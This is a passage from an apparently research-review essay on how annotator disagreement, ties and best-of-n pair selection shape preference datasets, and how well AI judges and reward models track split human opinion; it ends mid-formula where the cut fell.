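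Researchers sometimes drop an annotator who disagrees with the others too often. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers. The researchers left one person out of the human reference because that person agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56). The gap alone doesn't show whether the person was careless or had different tastes. Low agreement can also result from a habit of calling ties. In the aesthetic comparisons of *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. The paper concludes that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. But a rule that drops people with low agreement would also tend to remove the annotators who most often have no preference.

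*MER 2026* (2026) describes an emotion-recognition challenge whose organisers hired five annotators who had passed a qualification test. Three of them compared two descriptions of the emotions in each video, and the organisers kept only the 380 of 1,000 samples with consensus. Requiring consensus makes sense for a test that needs a clear right answer, but the resulting set can't measure how well a judge handles the other 620 samples.

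The instructions given to annotators affect the labels before any filtering. Developers often provide a rubric that asks annotators to apply a shared standard instead of their own taste. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset whose 3,603 annotators in five countries were told to follow their own opinions. Disagreement in such a dataset is easier to interpret as a difference in preference.

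A reward model trained on every individual vote may still not learn which pairs divide people. Zhang and colleagues trained standard Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels and again on all the individual labels. They checked whether a small gap between a model's scores for two responses identified pairs with significant disagreement, using a measure on which random guessing gets 0.5. With majority labels, the results were 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. With individual labels, they were 0.438 and 0.489. The models did not learn to distinguish split pairs from other pairs, although in theory training on individual votes should have narrowed the score gaps on split pairs.

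### Chosen ties and equal scores

Ties are common in both human and AI-labelled data. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, found ties in 29.4% of an early set of Chatbot Arena conversations and in 17.0% of the 383,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used training dataset scored by GPT-4.

A tie means something different in Arena than in UltraFeedback, so comparing the two doesn't show that people tie more often than GPT-4. An Arena user sees two answers together and chooses to call them equal. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and Guo and colleagues counted a tie when the weighted totals matched. The number of matches depends partly on how fine the scoring scale is, as in Landesberg's test of GPT-5.

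Human ratings produce the same kind of tie. *BayesJudge* (2026) converted the ratings of summaries in the SummEval dataset into 8,000 pairwise judgments. Of these, 14.69% were ties, although the raters never said that two summaries were equally good. The rates were similar for experts (15.93%) and crowdworkers (13.94%).

Tie rates also depend on which answers people see. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that ties in Chatbot Arena concentrate among closely matched models. The Arena and UltraFeedback counts come from different prompts and models, which is another reason not to compare them directly.

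Researchers record a third kind of tie when a judge reverses its verdict after the answers switch order. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports tie rates of roughly 24% to over 45% on pairs of search results, and attributes them to such reversals. The rates rose as the results became harder to distinguish, so these ties carry some information about how hard a pair is to judge.

Ties can also disappear when developers convert scored answers into pairs with a winner. The binarised version of UltraFeedback labels one answer in each pair as preferred, but Guo and colleagues found that 12.1% of its pairs had equal scores. In one pair, both answers correctly said that Ninette de Valois was a ballet dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 gave each 8.5, but the dataset labels one as preferred and the other as rejected, so a model trained on that label learns a preference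 that isn't in the scores.

### Tie rates when people and judges see the same answers

A fair comparison needs people and judges to assess the same pairs. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* did this with 5,103 single-turn battles from Search Arena, a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. People called 20.5% of the battles ties and marked both answers as bad in another 11.4%, or 31.9% in total. The 4.25% reported earlier for GPT-4.1 is less than a seventh of that. The published counts imply that the judge called a tie on about 9% of the battles that people had tied.

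Part of this gap may come from the instructions. People had one button for "both good" and another for "both bad". The judge had a single tie option, and its prompt recommended a tie when both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Two different but equally useless answers don't fit that description. The judge, GPT-4.1, is also an older model, and its tie rate with this prompt may not hold for other judges or prompts.

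Casu and colleagues got the opposite result when they inferred ties from separate scores. Their human annotators tied on 23% of items, while six AI judges tied on 22% to 42%, with five of the six tying more often than the humans. In the team's other tests, where the prompt asked for a choice between A and B and offered no tie, the same judges returned only 7 ties in 75,766 verdicts.

| Pairs | Who judged | How a tie arose | Tie rate |
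|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena conversations | People | Direct verdict | 29.4% |
| MultiPref | People | Direct verdict | 26.3% |
| SummEval | People | Equal ratings | 14.7% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Equal scores | 17.0% |
| Search Arena, single-turn | People | Direct verdict, including "both bad" | 31.9% |
| Search Arena, single-turn | GPT-4.1 | Direct verdict | 4.25% |
| Casu and colleagues' 120 pairs | People | Annotator's verdict | 23% |
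| Casu and colleagues' 120 pairs | Six AI judges | Equal scores | 22–42% |

The MultiPref figure comes from *ResponseRank* and is a share of individual labels, after the removal of very long answers.

Models can also choose a noncommittal answer more often than people do when the form offers one. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three law-trained annotators and ten models answer 14 questions about the reasoning in 220 US Supreme Court opinions, such as whether an opinion followed the text of a law or its purpose. Each question offered two positions and a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say". For seven of the ten models, the most common mismatch was the model choosing "hard to say" where a person had taken a position. These seven models therefore chose that option more often than the annotators did, even though they were instructed to use it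 only when the evidence was missing or balanced.

All ten models chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers, so the models' uncertainty carried some information about human disagreement. But the task was to interpret a text, not choose a preferred answer, and "hard to say" could mean that the opinion contained no evidence. The study shows that models don't always force a choice, but it doesn't show how they label preference pairs.

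Ties matter for measuring disagreement because many disagreements involve them. Among the five annotators whom Casu and colleagues kept, 63% of disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a winner. When both people picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. In Jha's figures for MultiPref, the expert and crowd verdicts differed on 23.6% of the unanimous pairs but had opposite winners on only 9.2%, so about three-fifths of these differences also involved a tie.

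### What training loses without ties

Developers often leave ties out of training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. The developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs whose answers were similar in quality. The Qwen2 team used a reward model to select the best and worst of several answers, which avoids most ties.

Dropping ties can make a nearly indifferent group look opinionated. Suppose that 12 of 100 people prefer A, 8 prefer B and 80 call a tie. Without the ties, the vote is the same 60/40 split as in the earlier table, which at β = 0.1 moves the tuned model towards giving A 98.3% of the time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* instead counts each tie in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 as half a vote for each side. In this example, that would give a 52/48 vote and lower the figure to 69%.

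Dropping ties is more defensible when the goal is to rank models. Lee drops them because a tie doesn't indicate which model is better, and presents the analysis as a best case. Including ties reduced the estimated margins between models and raised the number of judgments needed to detect a difference. A margin calculated only from decisive votes therefore overstates how strongly the whole group favours one model.

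Ordinary DPO has no good way to use a tie, because it needs a winner and a loser. Guo and colleagues point out that if one answer is labelled the winner anyway, every update raises its probability relative to the other's. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of ties in machine translation. For each sentence, they sampled 32 translations and made a tied pair from the two with the closest automatic quality scores, marking the slightly higher one as the winner. Adding these ties to the clear pairs made DPO's translations worse and kept the model closer to its starting point, as the theory predicts for an even preference. No person had labelled these pairs as ties, so the experiment shows the effect of near-equal scores rather than human indifference.

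### Training that models ties

Tie-aware training gives ties their own probability. Guo and colleagues' method, TODO, and one of the two methods that Chen and colleagues tested use a formula that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. If d is A's reward minus B's, α is a positive threshold and σ is the logistic function, then

P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. An answer now has to be better by a margin to be a likely winner. A gap of 0.52 and a threshold of 0.32 reproduce the earlier example of 55% for A, 30% for B and 15% ties, which the Bradley-Terry model can't do.

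Training on a tied pair moves the rewards of its two responses closer together if they differ and leaves them unchanged if they are equal. Chen and colleagues found that this method let them add ties without the loss of quality seen in ordinary DPO.

Guo and colleagues compared TODO with DPO on Mistral-7B, a small open model. They measured how often each trained model picked the preferred answer in test pairs.

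| Training data | DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Adding ties improved TODO's accuracy on the human Arena data but reduced it on UltraFeedback, where a tie is a pair of responses with equal scores. That would make sense if people's ties are more informative than equal scores, but the differences are small and come from one model. The test also measures how well TODO picks winners, so it doesn't show whether TODO learned which pairs people would tie.

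The threshold limits the tie rate the model can predict, which is highest when two answers are equally good. Chen and colleagues chose a value that sets this maximum at 50%, while TODO's usual threshold of 0.5 sets it at 24.5%.

With a fixed threshold, the formula's training loss for one tie equals the combined loss for one vote for A and one vote for B, apart from a constant. Tie-aware training stops a tie from counting as a win, but it therefore still treats a unanimous tie and an even split alike, as half-votes do. Both lead to a reward gap of zero and the same predicted tie rate.

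### When a judge's tie matches people's

A judge can declare more ties without choosing the right pairs. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied this with pairs of answers to factual questions. One answer in each pair had citation-like features such as source labels, and the researchers varied how much the answers differed in substance.

A tie is correct when both answers have identical content. In a second set of 100 pairs, one answer was slightly more specific, and human annotators called ties on 96% of them. Zhao and colleagues call a judge's tie on such a pair calibrated, because people also see little difference between the answers. In a third set of 100 pairs, the answer that included citations omitted or weakened a step in the reasoning. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs, so a judge's tie there hides a difference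 that people can see.

With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 85.8% of one set of identical-content pairs. This preference disappeared when stricter prompts told the judges to ignore citations, but the judges also began to call ties on the third set. At the second-strictest level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied on 42% of those pairs and DeepSeek V4-Flash on 33%, against 9% for people. People had also called a tie on only 12% of the pairs Claude tied and 15% of the pairs DeepSeek tied. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the better answer 2% of the time.

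Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost distinctions by splitting the task in two. A first call reduced each answer to a record of its conclusion, reasoning and missing support, without the citation formatting, and a second call compared the records. The three commercial judges then picked the better answer in 97% to 100% of cases, at five to six times the cost of a single call. The first call may already do part of the judging, because it notes missing support.

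The evidence that judges' ties are calibrated is weaker than the evidence that they are excessive. On the second set, the judges called ties on 96% to 100% of pairs and matched the human labels on 94% to 96%. A judge that called every pair a tie would have matched 96%, so this agreement doesn't show that the judges could tell which pairs people would call ties. The study also had only two annotators per pair, too few to compare a judge's tie rate with the distribution of human labels on any one pair.

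## Pairs built from the best and worst of several candidates

Because AI judges are cheap, developers often use one to score several answers to each prompt, then train on only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. This method, called best-of-n pair construction, can change the spread of opinion in two ways. The judge's scores determine which answer is marked as preferred, and the selection rule leaves all other comparisons out of the dataset.

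### How developers build the pairs

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, describe the usual recipe:

1. Sample n answers to a prompt from the language model that is about to be trained.
2. Score each answer with a reward model.
3. Label the highest-scoring answer "chosen" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected".
4. Discard the rest.
5. Train the language model on the resulting pairs, usually with DPO.

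A common choice for n is five. Five answers could form ten pairs, so the recipe keeps one comparison and drops nine.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar call this version best-vs-worst in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026). In the other common version, best-vs-random, the rejected answer is picked at random from those that did not score highest. The scores can come from an AI judge or a person instead of the reward model.

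The Qwen2 team's selection of the best and worst answers, mentioned earlier, follows this method. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares it with several variants. Some take the candidates from a pool of models, as UltraFeedback does by sampling four of 17 models for each prompt. Others skip the scoring, as Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset does by using GPT-4's answer as the chosen one and an answer from the weaker LLaMA-13B as the rejected one. Its labels therefore record which model wrote each answer, not anyone's opinion of it.

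Developers can also keep the candidates ranked in the middle. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares every pair of candidates on a fixed list of criteria, such as whether the source documents support the answer. It drops only the ties, but that still leaves just 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons.

### The effect of selection and the effect of the judge

Suppose a model writes answers in two styles, A and B, equally often, and a judge scores every A answer above every B answer. Two randomly drawn answers differ in style half the time, so A beats B in half of all random pairs. With four answers, the best and worst differ in style unless all four share a style. That happens with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8, so A beats B in 7/8 of best-worst pairs.

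Now suppose people label the pairs, and 60% of them always prefer style A while 40% always prefer style B. If a randomly chosen person labels each random pair, A beats B in 30% of all pairs, B beats A in 20%, and the remaining 50% contain two answers in the same style.

| Who ranks the answers | How the pair is built | A beats B | B beats A | Same style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that always prefers A | Random pair | 50% | 0% | 50% |
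| Judge that always prefers A | Best and worst of four | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| One random person per prompt | Random pair | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| One random person per prompt | Best and worst of four | 52.5% | 35% | 12.5% |
| Average score from many people | Best and worst of four | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% |

When the judge ranks the answers, B never wins against A, however developers build the pairs. Picking the best and worst of four answers makes comparisons between the two styles more common, whoever does the ranking. If one random person ranks all four, A still wins 60% of those comparisons and B wins 40%, so the fitted reward gap is still 0.405. But if developers average many people's scores before picking the best and worst, A wins every time and the data look exactly like the judge's.

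This example assumes that each person's preference is firm, but selection has a stronger effect when preferences are weak and inconsistent. Suppose everyone leans slightly towards A and picks it over B 60% of the time, in line with the Bradley-Terry model. An answer needs an unusually high score to come first of four and an unusually low one to come last, and A answers are more likely to get the high scores. Under the standard extension of the model to rankings, A wins about 68% of the best-and-worst pairs that compare the two styles, and the reward gap rises from 0.405 to 0.74. An AI judge with a slight, noisy preference for one style would therefore appear to prefer it more strongly in a best-of-n dataset than in ordinary comparisons.

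Pukdee and colleagues show how the reward gap depends on n. Their theory assumes that one true reward ranks all the answers, so it has no disagreement between people. They first analyse a simplified case in which the rejected answer is a fresh random sample from the model. If each individual answer is rare, the reward that best fits the data is

r(y) = (n − 1) log F(y) + constant

where F(y) is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than y. Take one answer at the 90th percentile of the model's output and another at the 50th. With n = 2, the fitted reward implies a 64% preference for the first. With n = 4 it implies 85%, and with n = 16 over 99.9%. Nobody's opinion of the two answers has changed. The gap depends on n and on how many of the model's other answers rank between them, so it can't be read as the share of people who prefer one to the other.

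In actual best-vs-worst and best-vs-random pairs, the answer with the higher true reward always wins, so the best-fitting gap has no finite limit, as with the constant labels discussed earlier. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if developers cap the rewards, then as n grows the fitted gaps approach those of simplified cases like the one above.

A larger n also means that middling answers rarely appear in the pairs, so the reward model learns less about how they compare. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large n when preference labels are scarce and a small n when generating answers is the main expense.

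### Score margins and filters

The score margin is the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Xiao, Ye and colleagues tested which margins produce the best model. For each prompt they sampled 200 answers and picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to the points one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven answers form 21 possible pairs. They trained four starting models on each kind of pair, 84 models in all, and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions where a GPT-4 model judges the answers.

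The best results usually came from pairing an answer scoring two standard deviations above the mean with one scoring two below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.18%, about 3 percentage points higher than the usual method of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Training on two good answers with close scores gave only 34.63%. With the usual method, raising the number of candidates from 5 to 200 brought no steady improvement and often made the model worse.

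In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that moderate margins worked best. A Llama model scored answers from 0 to 9. Training on pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 gave an average benchmark score 1.29 points higher than training on pairs that differed by 1, and 5.42 points higher than training on pairs that differed by 4 or more. Results also improved when the chosen answer scored at least 8, and when different models' answers to a prompt received similar scores.

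These results are a good reason for developers to leave out close pairs, but the benchmarks measure answer quality, not whether the model can express a minority view. Requiring a two-point margin removes every pair that the judge scores as nearly equal, though it may not remove the pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues found that small gaps in a reward model's scores identified such pairs no better than chance in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. A pair that divides people can therefore pass the filter and enter the dataset with a clear winner.

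Some filters remove labels that people have already given. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the answers in five open preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, the model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The team then built UltraMix, a selection from all five datasets that favours pairs where the reward model's scores match the label. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five, and gave better results on key benchmarks.

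One of those four datasets, HelpSteer, contains human ratings. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some of the mismatches come from arbitrary choices between nearly identical answers, and removing those probably improves the data. But a mismatch can also mean that people liked an answer that the reward model scores poorly. The filter removes both kinds of mismatch, so a human-labelled dataset loses some of the opinions that differ from the reward model's.

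A wide margin may also reflect where the answers came from. Wang and colleagues paired chosen answers from GPT-4o with rejected answers from the model they were training. A linear classifier easily separated the two groups, and the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. They infer that the model was learning superficial features of GPT-4o's writing. A preference for those features would look unanimous in the data even if nobody had compared the answers.

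### When several answers share the top score

Best-of-n selection needs one answer to score higher than the others, and often none does. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Because it used only about 20 distinct scores, two answers to the same prompt tied 66.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the reference labels supplied with the data. At least two answers shared the top score in 99% of cases. Selecting by GPT-5's scores found the answer with the best reference label 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. It achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have.

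Suppose the judge scores four answers 85, 85, 85 and 70. Three answers are tied for best, but the program that builds the pairs still has to choose one of them. If two are in style A and one is in style B, a random draw picks style A two times out of three. Over many prompts, these draws produce wins for both styles that look like divided opinion, although the judge scored the tied answers the same and no person was involved.

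Choosing the first tied answer in the list can be worse. If the candidates come from several models in a fixed order, the first model's answer is chosen whenever it ties for best. If all four answers tie, the rejected answer is also arbitrary, so the pair reflects no preference by the judge.

Scoring each answer several times breaks many ties but doesn't necessarily find better answers. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer on 500 prompts, ties for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

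Direct comparison did much better with only two candidates. On the 7,000 pairs described earlier, it cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which somewhat inflate both improvement figures.

With four candidates, direct comparison did worse than scoring each one separately. Landesberg had the judge compare all six possible pairs for each prompt, which captured 12.3% of the possible improvement with GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 26.2% for separate scores. With GPT-5, the figures were 68.6% and 79.8%, though that test had only 40 prompts. In work by He and colleagues, separate scores also produced better trained models, with a benchmark average of 43.45 compared with 41.47 for pairwise judging. The fall in ties on the 7,000 pairs therefore doesn't show that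 direct comparison improves the data for best-of-n training.

Most of these experiments used answers from different models or from the same model with different instructions. The usual method is to sample every answer from one model with one prompt, which makes the candidates more alike. Landesberg tested this method on 24 prompts. The judge's scores tied on 69.4% of comparisons, and its choices captured only 2.2% of the possible improvement. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that with the usual method, the judge may often be choosing among answers it can barely tell apart.

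### When the candidates are too similar

No one can vote for a view that none of the candidates expresses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the study behind the Community Alignment dataset, measured how often views are missing in this way by comparing what people prefer with what models write.

The survey company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and chose a favourite from four answers to each. One was the default answer from a Llama model. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

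Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to place each answer on these dimensions. GPT-4o's labels had matched the researchers' 80–91% of the time.

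People's preferences varied widely within every country, but in English nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. The models' range covered only 41% of people. The other 59% leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any of the 21 models on at least one of the two dimensions.

Some of this difference is probably noise, because each person's position is based on about 14 choices across the two dimensions, while each model's is based on about 42 prompts, so chance spreads the people out more. The people also chose from answers written to differ, while the models wrote their default answers. The comparison is still a fair guide to preference data, because developers usually sample their candidates from models' default behaviour.

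On average, a set of four sampled answers included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and 93% of sets of 64 answers would contain at least one. But if the judge ranked traditional answers last, the best-and-worst rule would label a traditional answer "rejected" in 93% of the pairs and "chosen" in almost none.

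The researchers' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which a set that already has one kind of answer is less likely to get another of the same kind. They asked one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply, so that it could make each answer different from the ones before it. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither value.

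They then tested whether a model could learn from these candidates. They built three datasets from PRISM prompts: one with answers sampled independently from a single Llama model, one with PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and one with negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o labelled every dataset, each time choosing the answer that better fitted one target value. The researchers applied four methods, including DPO, to two Llama models and had GPT-4o judge whether the new answers expressed the target value better than the original model's.

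Models trained on either set of independently sampled answers did little better than chance, while those trained on negatively correlated answers won about 70–90% of comparisons. Varied answers from one model were therefore more useful than independent answers from 21 models. The same judge labelled the data and assessed the results, so any bias could affect both. The experiment shows that varied candidates make a minority preference learnable, but it taught each model one value at a time and didn't test whether a single model would learn the mixture of preferences in a population.

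More varied candidates preserve disagreement only if the labels also vary. In the earlier example, if every set had two A answers and two B answers, a judge that always prefers A would choose an A answer as best and a B answer as worst in every pair, up from 7/8 of pairs.

People chose the preferred answers in the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divided. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four answers came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's default.

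### Choosing pairs for diversity

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep ordinary sampling but change which answers go into the pair. Their method, DivPO, scores the candidates with a reward model and groups the answers that score near the top and those that score near the bottom. A threshold, ρ, sets how far each group extends, as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest score. DivPO takes the most unusual answer in the top group as the chosen one and the most typical answer in the bottom group as the rejected one. At ρ = 0, this gives an ordinary best-and-worst pair. Unusualness can be measured by how low a probability the model gives the answer, by how rare its words are among the candidates, or by having another language model pick the most different answer.

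The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people, giving each a first name, a home city and an occupation. Separately, the team trained it to list five words for a story with a given title, and had the original model write full stories from those words.

| Task | Method | Diversity | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | Original model | 24.1% unique details | 0.141 |
| Invented people | DPO | 8.5% | 0.139 |
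| Invented people | DivPO | 54.1% | 0.141 |
| Full stories | Original model | 766 different words | 0.161 |
| Full stories | DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| Full stories | DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| Full stories | DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

The figures for invented people come from versions of DPO and DivPO that sample new answers during training. Before training, the original model named more than 10% of its people Astrid. DPO made the repetition worse, while DivPO more than doubled the original model's diversity at the same reward score. In the five-word task, DivPO with ρ = 30% used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its reward score was 6.4% lower. Both methods used the same candidates, reward model and training procedure in that task, so the gain in variety came from the choice of pairs. For stories, the widest threshold gave the most varied words but the lowest score.

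Lanchantin and colleagues did not measure opinions, and a greater variety of names or words is weak evidence of a wider range of opinions. A model can express one view in many ways, and two opposite answers may differ by a single word. The Community Alignment researchers found, for example, that raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, did not consistently produce a wider range of values.

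DivPO also isn't designed to match the proportions of opinion. It favors an answer for being rare, whether 40% of people would prefer it or 1%. The answer must still score well enough with the reward model, so if every B answer scores near the bottom, none can become the chosen answer. To find out whether DivPO's pairs represent people's views, researchers would have to sort the answers by the view they express, then compare each view's win rate with the votes of several people on the same prompts.

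## The same comparisons judged by AI and by many people

Researchers can test whether an AI judge's verdicts reflect human disagreement by giving it items that several people have already labelled. Experiments so far have found little sign that the verdicts show where people divide. But most of these experiments compared the judge with a majority vote or an average, neither of which contains the full range of human opinion.

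### Verdicts on split pairs

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets they had used to study human disagreement. They used the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark based on Chatbot Arena conversations, and counted how often the AI judge named a winner instead of calling a tie. They sorted the pairs by how people had voted. A pair was an agreed preference if no annotator chose the answer the majority rejected, and an agreed tie if most annotators called a tie.

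| How people voted | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Split | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Split, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the AI judge picked a winner just as often when people were split as when they agreed. It called more ties where people had also called ties, so its ties are some evidence of indifference. But a developer with only the judge's labels couldn't use them to find the pairs people disagreed on, because the ties contain almost no information about disagreement.

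The pattern is weaker on HelpSteer2, where the judge named a winner about seven percentage points less often on split pairs than on agreed preferences. The difference disappears for pairs with significant preferences on both sides. If the judge saw the same 500 HelpSteer2 test pairs as the reward models in this study, only about 120 of them were split, so the difference could be chance.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal evaluator would call a tie wherever people are likely to disagree. That is reasonable for a benchmark, where a tie penalises neither model, but in training data it would record people who disagree as having no preference.

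A judge that mirrored people would name a winner on many split pairs, because individual people do. In MultiPref, 26.3% of individual labels are ties, so people named a winner about 73.7% of the time across the dataset, almost exactly the judge's rate on split pairs. The judge was therefore not obviously more decisive than a person. To tell whether it erased the minority view, we would need to know which answer it picked and how often most people had rejected that answer.

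### Reward models on the same pairs

A reward model could show divided opinion more easily than a judge that names a winner, because it can give the two answers close scores. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. For the Bradley-Terry models, they converted each score gap into the probability that the higher-scoring answer would win. This probability can't fall below 50%, so even a model whose scores differed only by chance would average somewhat above that.

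The MultiPref model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 79% on agreed preferences and 66% on agreed ties. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67% and 58%. The model became less confident in general, as the mathematics predicts, but its score gaps identified strongly split pairs no better than chance.

Two much larger released models did no better on MultiPref. On the same detection measure, where 0.5 is chance, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.494 and Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron scored 0.400. With Nemotron, a randomly chosen strongly split pair had a narrower gap than a randomly chosen comparison pair only 40% of the time, so using its narrow gaps to find disagreement would work worse than picking pairs at random.

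Results were somewhat better for one model, which was trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined 1-to-5 scores. On average, it rated the two answers 1.57 points apart on agreed preferences, 1.22 on split pairs and 0.86 on agreed ties, so its gap on split pairs was about halfway between the other two. But the gaps varied so much from pair to pair that its detection score was still only 0.488.

### Refusals and unclear requests

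Zhang and colleagues did record which kind of answer the judge picked for some MultiPref pairs on which annotators had disagreed. The prompts for these pairs came from a dataset about harmful requests. When one answer complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%, and called the rest ties.

When both answers refused, the judge favoured refusals that did more than decline. A refusal that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of comparisons with one that didn't, and lost 12%. A refusal that plainly stated an inability to comply won 22% and lost 71%. Even refusals that criticised the user's request or values won 65%.

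If people were evenly divided on these pairs, the judge's 68% to 18% would greatly overstate the support for complying. But a split pair can also have a three-to-one vote, so we would need the human totals for the same pairs to know how far the judge departed from them.

The judge's lean was stronger in WildBench, a benchmark of requests from real users. Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts with a reward model that predicts how widely people's scores vary, then read the 50 it rated most divisive. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. In six others, the request was unclear and one model asked the user to clarify it. The model that asked lost five of the six comparisons. In a separate test on another set of unclear prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations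 and 6.94 to answers that asked for clarification.

No panel of people voted on the WildBench answers, and 21 cases are few. But if a developer trained on labels like these, the data would contain no votes for refusing on prompts where people are likely to disagree about whether to refuse. Constant labels like these would push a reward gap towards infinity.

### Twenty-five people per item

Four annotators give only a rough picture of how opinion divides. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more votes on each item. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 questions from real users with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. For each of 50 questions, they had 25 people rate each of 15 answers from 1 to 5 (18,750 ratings in total) and 25 people compare each of ten pairs of answers (12,500 labels). People often disagreed,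 and on some pairs their choices were split almost evenly across all the options.

Jiang and colleagues compared these labels with three kinds of model score. Two AI judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus (an open model built for evaluation), each scored the answers using two sets of criteria. Six reward models also scored them. For 56 language models, the score was the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to an answer's text. The researchers calculated the difference between a model's scores for the two answers in each pair, then correlated these differences with people's average preferences. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

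The likelihoods of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicted people's average preference better than GPT-4o's explicit judgments of overall quality did. Over all 500 pairs, the correlation with people's average preference was 0.431 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.404 for the best reward model, from the Tulu family, and 0.239 for GPT-4o. On the 325 most disputed pairs, the correlations fell to 0.271, 0.169 and 0.032, respectively. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models match human judgment less well where annotators disagree.

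The way they chose the disputed pairs weakens that conclusion. With a and b for the numbers of people who preferred each answer, t for the number who saw no difference and N for the total, they measured disagreement as

1 − (max(a, b) + t/2) / N

which is the same as

½ − |a − b| / 2N

Disagreement on this measure is highest when equal numbers of people prefer each option, which is also when the average preference is close to zero. Choosing the most disputed pairs therefore removes those with the largest average preferences. Correlation falls when the range of one variable narrows, just as height predicts weight less well among people of similar height. The measure also gives the same score when 25 people all see no difference as when 12 prefer each option and one is undecided, so the disputed pairs may include some on which people agreed.

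A standard formula estimates how much of the drop comes from selection alone. If r is the correlation over all pairs and u is the standard deviation of the average preferences after selection divided by the one before, the expected correlation is

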